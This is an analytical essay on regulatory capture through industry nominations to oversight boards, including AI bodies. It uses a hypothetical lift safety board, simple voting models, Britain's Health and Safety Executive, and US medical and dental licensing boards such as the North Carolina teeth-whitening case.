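# Industry nominations to AI oversight bodies and regulatory capture

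## What capture is and how industry gets a say in who sits on a board

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. One obvious place to look for it is the membership of oversight bodies: the boards, commissions, committees and standards authorities that set rules for firms, license them, test their products or advise the officials who do.

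Industries often help choose the members of the boards that oversee them. In the United States, banks elect some of the directors of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, doctors and dentists have helped choose the boards that license them, and drug makers nominate members of committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration. Some of the new bodies for artificial intelligence also have industry seats. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts AI among the fields most prone to capture, because the technology changes fast, the firms know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Defenders of these arrangements say industry members bring knowledge and cooperation, while critics say firms are choosing their own overseers. Settling the dispute requires first defining capture and what counts as a say in who sits on a board.

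### What counts as capture

The modern debate dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce, which firms lack: to obtain cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, restrict substitutes (such as margarine, for butter makers) and fix prices. Barriers to entry are usually more valuable to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

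He argues that voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to notice. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but finding out about them would have taken any one household more effort than the knowledge was worth. The oil industry, meanwhile, could offer politicians votes and campaign money.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never contains the phrase "regulatory capture". The article also claims too much, a flaw that a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put first among its weaknesses. Its method is a bigger problem. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, so that whoever gained must have wanted it. But nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners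 will almost always find some.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The evidence should also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

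A hypothetical Lift Safety Board, which licenses the companies that install and maintain passenger lifts, shows how influence differs from capture. Suppose the lift makers bring the board ten years of fault records showing that monthly inspections catch everything that weekly ones do, and the board drops its weekly rule. The firms have lobbied successfully and saved money, but this is influence rather than capture because passengers are as safe as before. It would be capture if the firms had withheld records of faults that monthly inspections miss, and had kept winning concessions that way.

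Capture is harder to identify in real cases. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the litigation the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that late fees were a kind of interest, which meant that Citibank had to follow only South Dakota's more lenient law. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and the bank won. Kwak (2014) describes the case in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. It looks like capture, but he concedes that sparing banks fifty sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper, and that the OCC might simply have read the statute that way.

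Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test may miss some real capture. It is still the right test for comparing ways of choosing a board, because under a looser one, every board whose decisions ever pleased a firm would look captured, no matter who appointed it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and the agency. Firms can use capture to get more regulation or less. Stigler's airlines wanted regulation because it kept rivals out. Other firms want softer rules, fewer inspections, and penalties that are never imposed. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens regulation *corrosive capture*, and they think much of the alarm of recent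 decades has been about it.

### Money, outlook and selection

Material capture works through what a regulator stands to gain or lose. Kwak's examples include bribes, an agency's dependence on firms for funding, pressure from legislators whom the industry supports, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. Firms can also frighten a regulator with the prospect of a political or legal fight.

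Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings of the world. Regulators lean towards the views of people they identify with, look up to or meet often. In 2010, staff who were setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to an employee of the bank regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

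Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from laboratory experiments. In one that Kwak cites, people gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. In another, players in a bargaining game made better offers to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. These experiments are very different from setting a bank's capital requirements, and Kwak says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a regulatory outcome. Carpenter and Moss do not relax their standard because cultural capture is hard to prove. They count a change in regulators' outlook as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it.

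A say in appointments doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Job offers and friendly dinners influence regulators who are already in office. Firms that choose the regulator can skip both by picking someone who already agrees with them, and who may be entirely honest.

### Five routes to the same seat

One of the lift board's seven seats is vacant, and Margaret Pell, chief engineer at the country's largest lift maker, is about to fill it. A minister is the appointing authority, the official who normally makes the final choice. Pell could have been chosen in several ways.

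In the weakest arrangement, the minister consults industry but doesn't have to ask for its advice or follow it. For example, he calls the lift makers' association, which speaks well of Pell, and he appoints her.

With an open list, the association has a nomination right, which is a formal power to put names forward. It sends three names, including Pell's. The minister picks her, but he could have rejected all three and appointed a retired accident investigator instead. The Catholic Church appoints bishops in roughly this way. The papal ambassador proposes three candidates, and the pope may accept one or consult further (Barberà and Coelho, 2004, *On the rule of k names*).

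A reserved seat must go to someone from the industry, whoever proposes the person. In this case, the statute requires a working engineer from a lift company and leaves the minister to find one. He chooses Pell, perhaps because her colleagues complain that she is too strict. A reserved seat gives the firms less than an open list in one respect, since they have no formal part in choosing the person. It ranks higher because the minister must appoint somebody from the industry, whether or not he wants to.

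Under a binding list, the minister must appoint one of the association's names. Governors of Brazilian states choose their chief prosecutors this way, from three names that the prosecutors propose. The strongest route is direct election, in which the lift companies vote Pell onto the board and the minister has no say.

How much a binding list constrains the minister depends on its length. Barberà and Coelho work through a case with four candidates, which fits the lift board well. Suppose Pell, Quayle, Rudd and Stott are all willing to serve. The association prefers them in that order, while the minister prefers Rudd, then Quayle, then Pell, then Stott. The association knows the minister's ranking and draws up its list accordingly.

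| Names the list must have | The association's best list | The minister appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pell | Pell |
| 2 | Pell, Stott | Pell |
| 3 | Pell, Quayle, Stott | Quayle |
| 4 | Pell, Quayle, Rudd, Stott | Rudd |

The association has all the power when its list has one name, and the minister has it when the list includes everyone. For lists of intermediate length, Stott's presence in the pool greatly affects who is chosen, even though he will never get the job himself. Without him, a two-name list would produce Quayle and a three-name list would produce Rudd. It is therefore worthwhile for the association to pad its list with a candidate who has no chance.

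If the two sides will meet again, the minister can threaten to appoint Stott should the association try the trick. If the association believes him, a two-name list may still lead to Quayle's appointment. So a binding list of three from a pool of four gives the association much less power than a binding list of three from a pool of forty, where it can leave out everyone it dislikes.

Treating "the association" as a single actor is also a simplification. Where each proposer votes for three candidates and the top three make the list, a majority that votes together can fill every place on it. If the large lift makers have that majority, the list may include nobody the small installers support, and the "industry" seat would then go to a candidate their competitors backed.

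### Votes, seats and powers

Pell's power once she is on the board depends on whether she can vote. A member without a vote can still argue, explain how a lift brake works and hear the others' doubts, but the board can decide against her without having to persuade her.

The share of seats also matters. On a board of seven, one seat gives the firms a voice and four give them a majority. If they have a majority, it hardly matters how carefully the minister chooses the other three members, who are public members and must have no material tie to the industry.

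The risk also depends on what the board decides. An advisory board's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. A board that writes standards can loosen them, which makes corrosive capture possible. A licensing board controls entry, and Stigler hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. If Pell votes on a rival's application for a licence, she could help keep competitors out of the lift business, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines.

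The number of industry members, their voting rights and the body's powers can easily matter more than how those members were chosen. One elected industry member without a vote on an advisory panel is less of a worry than four industry members chosen from an open list who together grant licences.

### When to blame the nomination rule

Suppose Pell was appointed from a binding list, the board then halved inspections at the lift makers' urging, and accidents rose. The list is an obvious possible cause, but there are others. The firms may have won over the minister long before, in which case he would have appointed someone like Pell under any rule. Or the board's staff, hoping for jobs at the lift makers, may have written the proposal to cut inspections themselves.

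Stigler thought that economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways were like people criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. Preaching to the commissioners, or to the people who appoint them, would not help, he argued, because the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railways. If he was right, the right to nominate board members may be another benefit that a strong industry has obtained from the state, and abolishing it would leave the industry as strong as before.

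A case against the rule therefore has to meet Carpenter and Moss's test and also show that the rule changed who sat on the board. Good evidence would be a letter in which the minister names the person he wanted but could not appoint, or association minutes that record why it passed over a stricter engineer. The case fails this second requirement when the minister can freely fill a reserved seat. Pell's soft decisions might be bad, but the firms did not put her on the board.

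It also has to show that the person changed the decision. If the vote was six to one, Pell's vote made no difference, so the evidence would have to come from drafts and minutes showing that her colleagues adopted her wording or her argument. Showing that her votes matched her employer's wishes is not enough. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that such a correlation may reflect legitimate representation, or a point on which the industry and the public want the same thing. The evidence therefore also has to cover what happened to passengers after the decision.

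The hardest part is separating the effect of the nomination list from those of lobbying, funding and job prospects. Comparing members from the list with others on the same board helps, since they hear the same cases under the same lobbying, but the two groups will also differ in expertise. Jurisdictions with different rules can be compared too, but governments that grant binding lists may be the ones where the industry was already strong, and the effects of that strength would be wrongly attributed to the list. A change of rule in one place is better evidence, especially if a court forced it and the industry had no say in the timing. If the minister then appointed different people while the other influences stayed the same, and those people restored the inspections and accidents fell, it would be hard to deny that the list had contributed to the problem.

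## How a nomination right could weaken or strengthen capture

If the lift makers nominate Margaret Pell to the Lift Safety Board, she will probably know more about lifts than anyone the minister would have found on his own. She will probably also see things more as a lift maker does. Defenders and critics of industry nominations agree on both points but disagree about which matters more.

### The case for letting firms nominate

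The minister's officials can check that Pell has an engineering degree, but her competitors know whether her brakes work. An association can therefore rank candidates by competence better than a minister can, if it cares about competence. Once appointed, Pell can warn her colleagues, before anyone relies on a proposed cable test, that it will miss the most common fault.

Ministers can also get expertise without giving industry a nomination right. The original board of Britain's Gangmasters Licensing Authority, which licenses suppliers of workers to farms and food processors, included representatives of the industries it regulated (Gangmasters Licensing Authority, 2014). The old board had 29 members and the new one had nine, all independent. Recruiter's *Governance reforms underway at Gangmasters Licensing Authority* (2014) reports that the minister, Karen Bradley, wanted the best skills and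 expertise in the regulated sectors. She expected to get them by abolishing the representatives' seats. She may have been wrong, but if a minister can hire someone with the necessary knowledge, such as a retired engineer, the need for that knowledge doesn't justify a nomination right.

The argument from compliance is better. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation* that firms break rules for reasons other than profit. Some don't know the rule, some are too badly run to follow it, and some think it a bad rule and resist it on principle, even when this hurts them. Pell can explain a rule to the trade in terms it uses. A company that watched her argue against the rule and lose also has less reason to think the board never understood the problem.

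Ayres and Braithwaite use a hypothetical example from the political scientist John Scholz to show the value of cooperation. A factory emits sulphur. If it adopts a new, cleaner process and the agency overlooks technical breaches, the factory removes 100 tons a year at a cost of $2 million. If neither trusts the other, the agency enforces the letter of the law and the factory does the legal minimum, removing 75 tons for $3 million. But either side can exploit the other's trust. The factory can cheat a lenient agency, spending $1 million and removing only 50 tons. The agency can wait until the factory has built its new process and then also demand the scrubber that the rules require, so that the factory removes 125 tons but spends $4 million. A board member whom both sides trust might prevent either from exploiting the other.

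A nomination right could also make industry influence more open. Firms without a seat will still lobby, in private meetings that nobody records. If Pell sits on the board, everyone knows who employs her, and a public member can ask her to justify a claim. This helps only to the extent that the seat replaces private lobbying, and nothing stops the association from continuing to lobby privately as well.

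Finally, a minister with a free choice might give the seat to a party donor who knows nothing about lifts, and a binding list would prevent that. How much this helps depends on whether the minister or the association is more likely to put the public first.

### The case against

The association can choose among a hundred competent engineers and nominate three who sincerely believe that weekly inspections are a waste of time. The minister sees only those three and would have trouble objecting to any of them.

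Pell may also want a second term, and a job to go back to. *Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which Braithwaite once headed, placed consumer representatives on government committees and made them report back. Few consumers read the reports, but those who did occasionally got a representative removed. Ayres and Braithwaite count this as a strength because it keeps representatives faithful to the people they speak for. That faithfulness is less attractive when a representative speaks for lift makers. If they can remove Pell in the same way, she will risk her seat by changing her mind when the evidence goes against them.

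A board member learns of the board's plans early. If the board plans surprise inspections of lifts that Pell's company made, she can leave the room for the vote, but she will already have seen the plan in the agenda. The board could keep enforcement papers from its industry members, but it would then lose their advice on the cases where technical detail matters most.

Like Stigler's airlines, the lift makers may also want stricter rules that keep rivals out. If a newcomer invents a lift without cables, Pell can vote to require cables in every lift, and the vote will look like a safety precaution.

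### Ayres and Braithwaite's third player

The conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the regulator. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulators and found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. These findings could reflect either productive cooperation or capture. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

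Ayres and Braithwaite propose *tripartism*, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full participant. The group gets all the information the regulator has, can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In the lift case, a tenants' association could read the fault records, attend the meeting at which the board and Pell's company agree how to fix a bad brake, and go to court if the board lets the company off.

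Capture then becomes more expensive. The company has to win over the tenants as well as the board, and if the law empowers several groups, it has to win over every one, because any of them can sue. If each group costs as much to win over as the board does, adding two groups triples the total cost. A group's members can also replace a leader the company has won over, or leave and start a rival group. Ayres and Braithwaite call this *contestable guardianship*.

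Ayres and Braithwaite don't think all sympathy for the firm is bad. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, 5 for exploiting a cooperative opponent and 0 for being exploited. (These numbers are conventional for this kind of game, rather than theirs.) In a single encounter, a regulator who cares only about his own points will double-cross a cooperative firm, since 5 beats 3. But if he gives the firm's points a weight above 0.4 and his own points the remaining weight, double-crossing is worth less to him than the 3 he gets from cooperating, so he cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although it would fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the public gains.

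But the same sympathy makes him tolerate cheating. At any weight above 0.2, letting the firm exploit him is worth more to him than the 1 point he would get by retaliating. With these payoffs, a nominee sympathetic enough to be reasonable will also let the firm cheat. With other payoffs, he could be reasonable and still punish cheating, but the problem explains why Ayres and Braithwaite want somebody outside the agency to be able to punish cheats.

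That outsider might be a zealot, since a union leader can win more votes by losing a dramatic fight than by negotiating a modest improvement. Scholz found across 34 American states that labour involvement made safety enforcement less effective at preventing injuries. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by counting complaints, which bad enforcement may itself cause, and that groups shut out of negotiations have little reason for restraint. These are fair answers to the evidence against tripartism, but they don't provide evidence for it. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), calls the case for it "purely theoretical". The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and so doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better.

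Tripartism also needs a third party with some power and information of its own. Workers often have unions to fill this role, but lift passengers have nobody comparable, and a consumer group that relies on lift makers for its technical facts will do little to check them.

### Britain's Health and Safety Commission

Tripartism, as Ayres and Braithwaite present it, mainly concerns enforcing existing rules. Extending it to appointments would mean giving the industry's opponents seats too. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which dates from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, did this for workplace safety. Hansard's *HC Deb 17 April 1991 vol 189 c189W* (1991) lists a chairman who had spent 27 years in industry, alongside members who included an electricians' union president and a department head from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions.

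Neither employers nor unions could nominate commissioners. The minister in charge only had to consult them. When an MP asked which bodies had a nomination right, a minister replied that none did, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 March 1992 vol 205 c181W* (1992). The minister has a similar duty to consult when appointing the board of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Commission's successor. Under *Additional Provisions Relating to the Constitution etc*, a schedule to the 1974 Act, the minister appoints three members after consulting employers' organisations, three after consulting employees' organisations and one after consulting local authorities. The minister may also appoint up to four others besides the chair.

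In 2016 the minister gave one of the three employee seats to Susan Johnson, a retired fire service chief executive and former director of the bakery chain Greggs. The TUC said he had not consulted it and no workers' body had supported her. His department told Hazards, a safety campaign magazine, that it had advertised the appointments widely, including to employees' organisations. Hazards also reports that three years earlier the minister had passed over the TUC's nominee, the leader of the firefighters' union, and chosen a retired union head whom no union backed.

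If the unions had held a binding list, they could have kept Johnson out. This is one of the best examples of how nominations can check a minister. But a binding list gives the same power to whoever holds it, and employers could use one to block a strict engineer just as easily.

Employers seem to have been content to share the HSE's board with unions. Martin Temple, who chaired the manufacturers' federation EEF, led a government review of the HSE. According to the public service union UNISON (2014), he found the board's overall balance right, including its union seats. EEF's members were among the firms the HSE regulates, so his finding is some evidence that shared seats bring cooperation, though not that they prevent accidents.

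### A worked example

How much harm a nominee can do depends on what happens if the minister says no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a similar problem in local budgets. A school superintendent wants to spend as much as possible, and voters can only accept or reject his proposal. They will accept a budget much larger than they want if rejection means having no school, but he has to moderate his demand if the law provides a tolerable fallback budget. In Oregon, the fallback was based on each district's spending in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year. Where the fallback is below what the median voter wants, the model implies that lowering it never reduces the approved budget and may increase it.

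The same reasoning applies to a list of nominees. In a hypothetical example, positions run from 0 (strict) to 1 (lax), and the public and the minister both want 0.3. If the association sends a binding list with nobody below 0.8, the minister has to appoint someone at 0.8.

If he can instead reject the list and appoint his own choice, with a penalty of 0.1 for delay and bad feeling, he will accept nobody more than 0.1 away from 0.3, so the association can get at most 0.4. This limit depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the board cannot sit until the seat is filled, the penalty might be 0.5, and he would again accept 0.8. A minister who can make a temporary appointment is in a much stronger position.

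Romer and Rosenthal restate an older result about voting. If people vote for whichever option is nearer to their own ideal, and anyone can propose an alternative, the median member gets what she wants. Suppose five of the lift board's seven members have ideals at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the minister fills the other two seats with people at 0.3, the median is 0.3. If two industry nominees at 0.8 take those seats instead, the median moves to 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if both nominees were at 1. The minister could bring it back to 0.3 by replacing the member at 0.4 with someone at 0.3.

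With four nominees at 0.8 and the other three members at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the median rises to 0.8, and the minister cannot change it by filling his three seats differently.

So far the nominees have only done harm, because the example has left out their knowledge. Suppose the board aims for its median member's position but misses by a random error. The variance of that error is 0.04 without industry knowledge and 0.01 with it. The public's average loss is the squared distance between the median and 0.3, plus the variance.

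| Industry nominees | Median | Squared bias | Error variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two with votes | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Four with votes | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Some without votes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two voting nominees halve the loss, while four multiply it by more than six. Better information reduces the loss by 0.03 here, which offsets the effect of a lax median only up to about 0.47.

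These results depend on the variances. If the minister could have learned as much from a retired engineer, two voting nominees would add only bias. Non-voting nominees do best only because the example assumes that firms will share as much without a vote as with one. If firms share less without a vote, so that the variance falls only to 0.02, the public does equally well with two voting nominees.

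### Persuasion, agendas and outlook

The example treats members' positions as fixed, but Pell will spend her time trying to change them. If she and her fellow nominees have no votes but persuade the median member to move from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss is 0.02, the same as with two voting nominees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the nominees misled that member or taught her something true about lifts.

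Control of the agenda can matter more than votes. Suppose the existing inspection rule stands at 0, stricter than almost anyone wants, and the median member is at 0.3. If Pell chairs the board and only she can put proposals to a vote, she can get a rule at 0.6 passed, because the median member finds it no worse than the old one. In that case, one nominee in the chair does more damage than two with ordinary votes. But if the existing rule is already at 0.3, she can't loosen it at all. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control a group's decision, although the range of such cases was still unknown.

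Cultural capture may also shift the views of the minister and of members the industry did not choose. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest a more mundane reason for going easy on firms: most people dislike conflict at work. Voting for a heavy fine is unpleasant when the company's chief engineer is sitting across the table.

Rating rules only from strict to lax would also miss the problem with the rule against cableless lifts, which is strict but still serves the incumbents. Evidence on a board with industry members therefore has to cover prices and new entrants as well as safety.

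Comparing real boards could test these predictions. If the median matters as much as it does in the example, medical and dental boards should behave much worse when the profession holds most of the votes than when it holds a large minority. Banks elect only some of the directors of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, and FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, has both industry and public governors. Both cases can be used to check whether an industry minority is as weak in practice as it is in the arithmetic. Industry nominees on the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees have no vote, so any influence they have must come through persuasion or other informal means.

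If an outside body had stopped the lift board from going beyond 0.4, the loss with four nominees would have been 0.02 instead of 0.26. American fishery councils set catch limits that depend on ceilings set by scientists, so their record should show whether such a ceiling can make a board safe even when the industry dominates it.

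## Medical and dental boards chosen by their own professions

In the United States, state licensing boards decide who may work as a doctor, a dentist or an acupuncturist, and they can take away a licence for misconduct. Members of the profession hold most of the seats on nearly all of these boards, so they are the closest real equivalent of the worked example's most harmful version, the lift board with four industry members out of seven. The boards also control entry to the profession, a power that Stigler expected every strong industry to seek.

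### How states fill the seats

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a report from a libertarian law firm that campaigns against licensing, finds that governors usually appoint the board members. But the law normally reserves most seats for licence holders, so a governor who wants a strict dental board has to find dentists who are willing to be strict.

In some states, a professional society also sends the governor a list of nominees, and the wording of the statute determines whether the governor must choose from it.

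Alabama law historically went further by making the medical association's governing committee, the Board of Censors, serve as the state board of medical examiners. Doctors who won seats on the committee therefore became state regulators, and the governor had no say in choosing them.

Other boards hold elections in which only licence holders can vote. Pacific Legal Foundation calls this practice corrupt in *New report highlights the corrupt practice of electing license board members* (Hunter, 2022). An elected dentist may simply agree with the dentists who voted for him, without the bribery that "corrupt" suggests.

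### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's State Board of Dental Examiners had eight members. The state's dentists elected six practising dentists, hygienists elected one member, and the governor appointed only the last, whom the statute called a "consumer". The statute gave public officials no way to remove an elected member, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

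Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, people without dental licences were offering the same service for less, some of them from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board. A few warned that customers might get hurt, but most were mainly worried about the low prices. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

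The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Its chief operations officer said that the board was "going forth to do battle". From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters telling teeth whiteners and manufacturers of whitening products to stop, and many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians against whitening teeth, and it suggested that mall operators consider evicting the whitening kiosks. The whiteners without dental licences left the market.

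North Carolina's dental law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have asked a court for an injunction or proposed a formal rule, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve. It relied instead on letters, which it could send without anyone's permission.

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, charged the board with shutting out competitors. The board said it was protecting the public, but the FTC rejected this defense, citing ample evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

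The Supreme Court had to decide whether competition law applied to the board. Federal law forbids competitors to band together against a rival, but it lets states restrict competition themselves. The Court had established this immunity in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a Californian scheme to support raisin prices. The dental board argued that it shared the state's immunity because it was a state agency.

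The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that if a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers are active in the market they regulate, the board has immunity only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. Both sides assumed that the dental board met the first condition, but the board didn't claim that anyone had supervised it.

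A supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must be able to veto or change the decision. Having the power to review decisions without using it is not enough, and the supervisor can't be active in the market.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, thought that professional ethics could blend with self-interest until even the dentists had trouble telling them apart, and he did not accuse them of bad faith. In a 1991 case about a city and a billboard company, the Court had refused to examine public bodies' motives as a reason to take away their immunity. Kennedy concluded that courts had to look at who controlled a body before granting it immunity. A plaintiff therefore does not have to show that the industry acted on purpose, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but still has to prove that the board unreasonably restrained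 trade.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, saying that practitioners had been running medical and dental boards since before Congress passed the first federal competition law in 1890. He conceded that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists, but said it would also know very little about dentistry. He pointed out that the Court had treated the scheme in *Parker* as the state's own, even though raisin growers had enormous influence over their own regulation. The state picked from the growers' nominees to fill the committee that drafted the plan, and the plan took effect only if 65 per cent of growers approved it.

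Alito also asked what a "controlling number" was and whether it might include an obstructive minority or a chair who sets the agenda. The majority did not answer either question.

The Supreme Court's rule does not depend on how board members got their seats, so it also covers practising dentists whom a governor picked freely. In the appeals court, Judge Barbara Keenan had stressed that dentists elected the board, and suggested that a board chosen by state officials would have a stronger claim to immunity.

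The whitening campaign meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture about as clearly as a real case can. The public had an interest in safe, cheap whitening, but dentists complained about their competitors' prices, the board acted on the complaints, and the competitors disappeared. It is harder to blame the elections, because a governor required to give six seats to practising dentists might easily have chosen six who whitened teeth and had the same fees to protect. The elections did, however, give members a reason to fear displeasing other dentists, who alone could remove them.

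A dispute in Texas suggests that a medical board can protect doctors' business even if doctors don't elect its members. The governor appoints the Texas Medical Board, which ruled that a doctor must meet a patient in person before treating them remotely. Teladoc, a company that sells cheap remote consultations, sued the board for restraining competition. If Teladoc was right about the rule, the board, which doctors dominated, had protected its own members' business.

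### How the states responded

*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) reports that plaintiffs filed more than a dozen similar suits soon after the ruling. States could restore their boards' immunity by supervising them or by giving practitioners fewer votes.

Georgia gave its governor the power and the duty to review licensing boards' rules and approve or veto them. Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send certain decisions to the attorney general. Mississippi set up a review commission of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state. All three measures added a supervisor without changing the boards' membership.

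Proper supervision is expensive. The average state has 39 boards, and their decisions range from codes of ethics to individual licences. Colorado, which already had officials reviewing licensing rules, employed 202 people in its division for professions and occupations, at a cost of $17.7 million a year. A governor who signs whatever the boards send him would probably fail the Court's test, but a court would rule on that only if somebody sued.

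Allensworth thinks changing the membership may therefore be more attractive. She would keep professionals on the boards for their knowledge but limit them to half of the members making any decision. She would also replace the usual consumer members with people who know about consumer issues. The three public members of the Texas acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired schoolteacher and the president of a construction company. They may all have been conscientious, but none claimed experience representing consumers, and they would have struggled to estimate how much a new training requirement would raise prices.

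### How many boards the professions control

Before Allensworth's survey, nobody knew how many boards resembled North Carolina's. She read the statutes of all fifty states and checked them against government websites. She counted a board only if people needed its licence to do the work and had to qualify for it through education, experience or an examination. That rule excluded voluntary certificates, simple registration and licences for businesses such as restaurants. She also left out state bar associations, which regulate lawyers.

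She found 1,790 boards. On 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, the law required a majority of members to hold a licence that the board issued. Some boards license several occupations, such as dentists and hygienists, whose interests may differ. If only one kind of licence holder counts towards the majority, the figure falls to 1,239 boards, or 69 per cent.

Allensworth has a good argument for using the higher figure. Colorado has a joint board for architects, engineers and land surveyors. Because the same people vote together repeatedly, the engineers can let the architects have a rule that makes architects more expensive this year, and the architects can return the favour next year. The engineers could gain from this trade even though a client who pays more for an architect has less to spend on engineering, since all three professions can end up better off at their clients' expense.

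The professions also have more control in practice than the statutes give them. Allensworth read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than eighty boards and found that public seats were especially likely to be empty. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had lacked one of its lay members for five years, which gave the reporters a majority at most meetings. Maine's board for radiologic technologists should have had four licence holders among nine members, but five seats were vacant and three of the remaining four members were licence holders. At some meetings of New Jersey's six-seat board of court reporting, two court reporters were the only members present, and they made the board's decisions.

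Voting rules sometimes have the same effect. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board can't vote on licensing examinations, which help determine how many competitors a dentist will have. Nurses aren't a majority on Texas's nursing board, but the board leaves admissions and discipline to a committee of two nurses and one lay member.

These examples come from boards that post minutes online, and Allensworth did not choose them at random, so they can't show how often vacancies change a board's decisions. They do show that counting the seats in a statute isn't enough to tell whether a board is balanced. A board with four nurses, two doctors and two consumers looks balanced, but if any five members can make a decision, four nurses and one doctor can decide without either consumer. Allensworth proposes forbidding a board to meet when licence holders are in the majority, which would also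 give the profession a reason to want the public seats filled.

The survey's main limit here is that it counted reserved seats rather than nomination rights, so it does not show how many of the 1,515 professional majorities were elected, how many came from a society's list, and how many a governor chose on his own.

Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) calls for abolishing some licences and reforming others. She requested records from several states and estimated from them that about thirty million Americans, a fifth of the workforce, hold a professional licence. Her 2017 article had used economists' estimate of almost 30 per cent. The arrangement she criticises is often called a "grand bargain", according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. A profession escapes government interference and enjoys public trust, and in return it polices itself.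 Whether it does so depends largely on what its boards do about dangerous members.

### Do boards with more outsiders punish more doctors?

Medical boards disciplined only about 0.06 per cent of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14 per cent in 1981. By the mid-1990s the rate had risen eightfold. Boards gained money, staff and a few non-doctors over the same period, so the increase alone can't show which change mattered.

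Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tried to separate them. They used records from 65 medical boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003, and compared each board with itself over time while allowing for national trends. If a board gained staff and its discipline of doctors then increased relative to boards with unchanged staffing, the difference would count as an effect of staffing. This method controls for permanent differences between states, such as how litigious their populations are.

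| Change in the board | Extra disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|
| It becomes independent of other state departments | 1.66 |
| It gains one member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 |
| It gains one full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 |
| Non-doctors gain a larger share of seats | No statistically significant effect |

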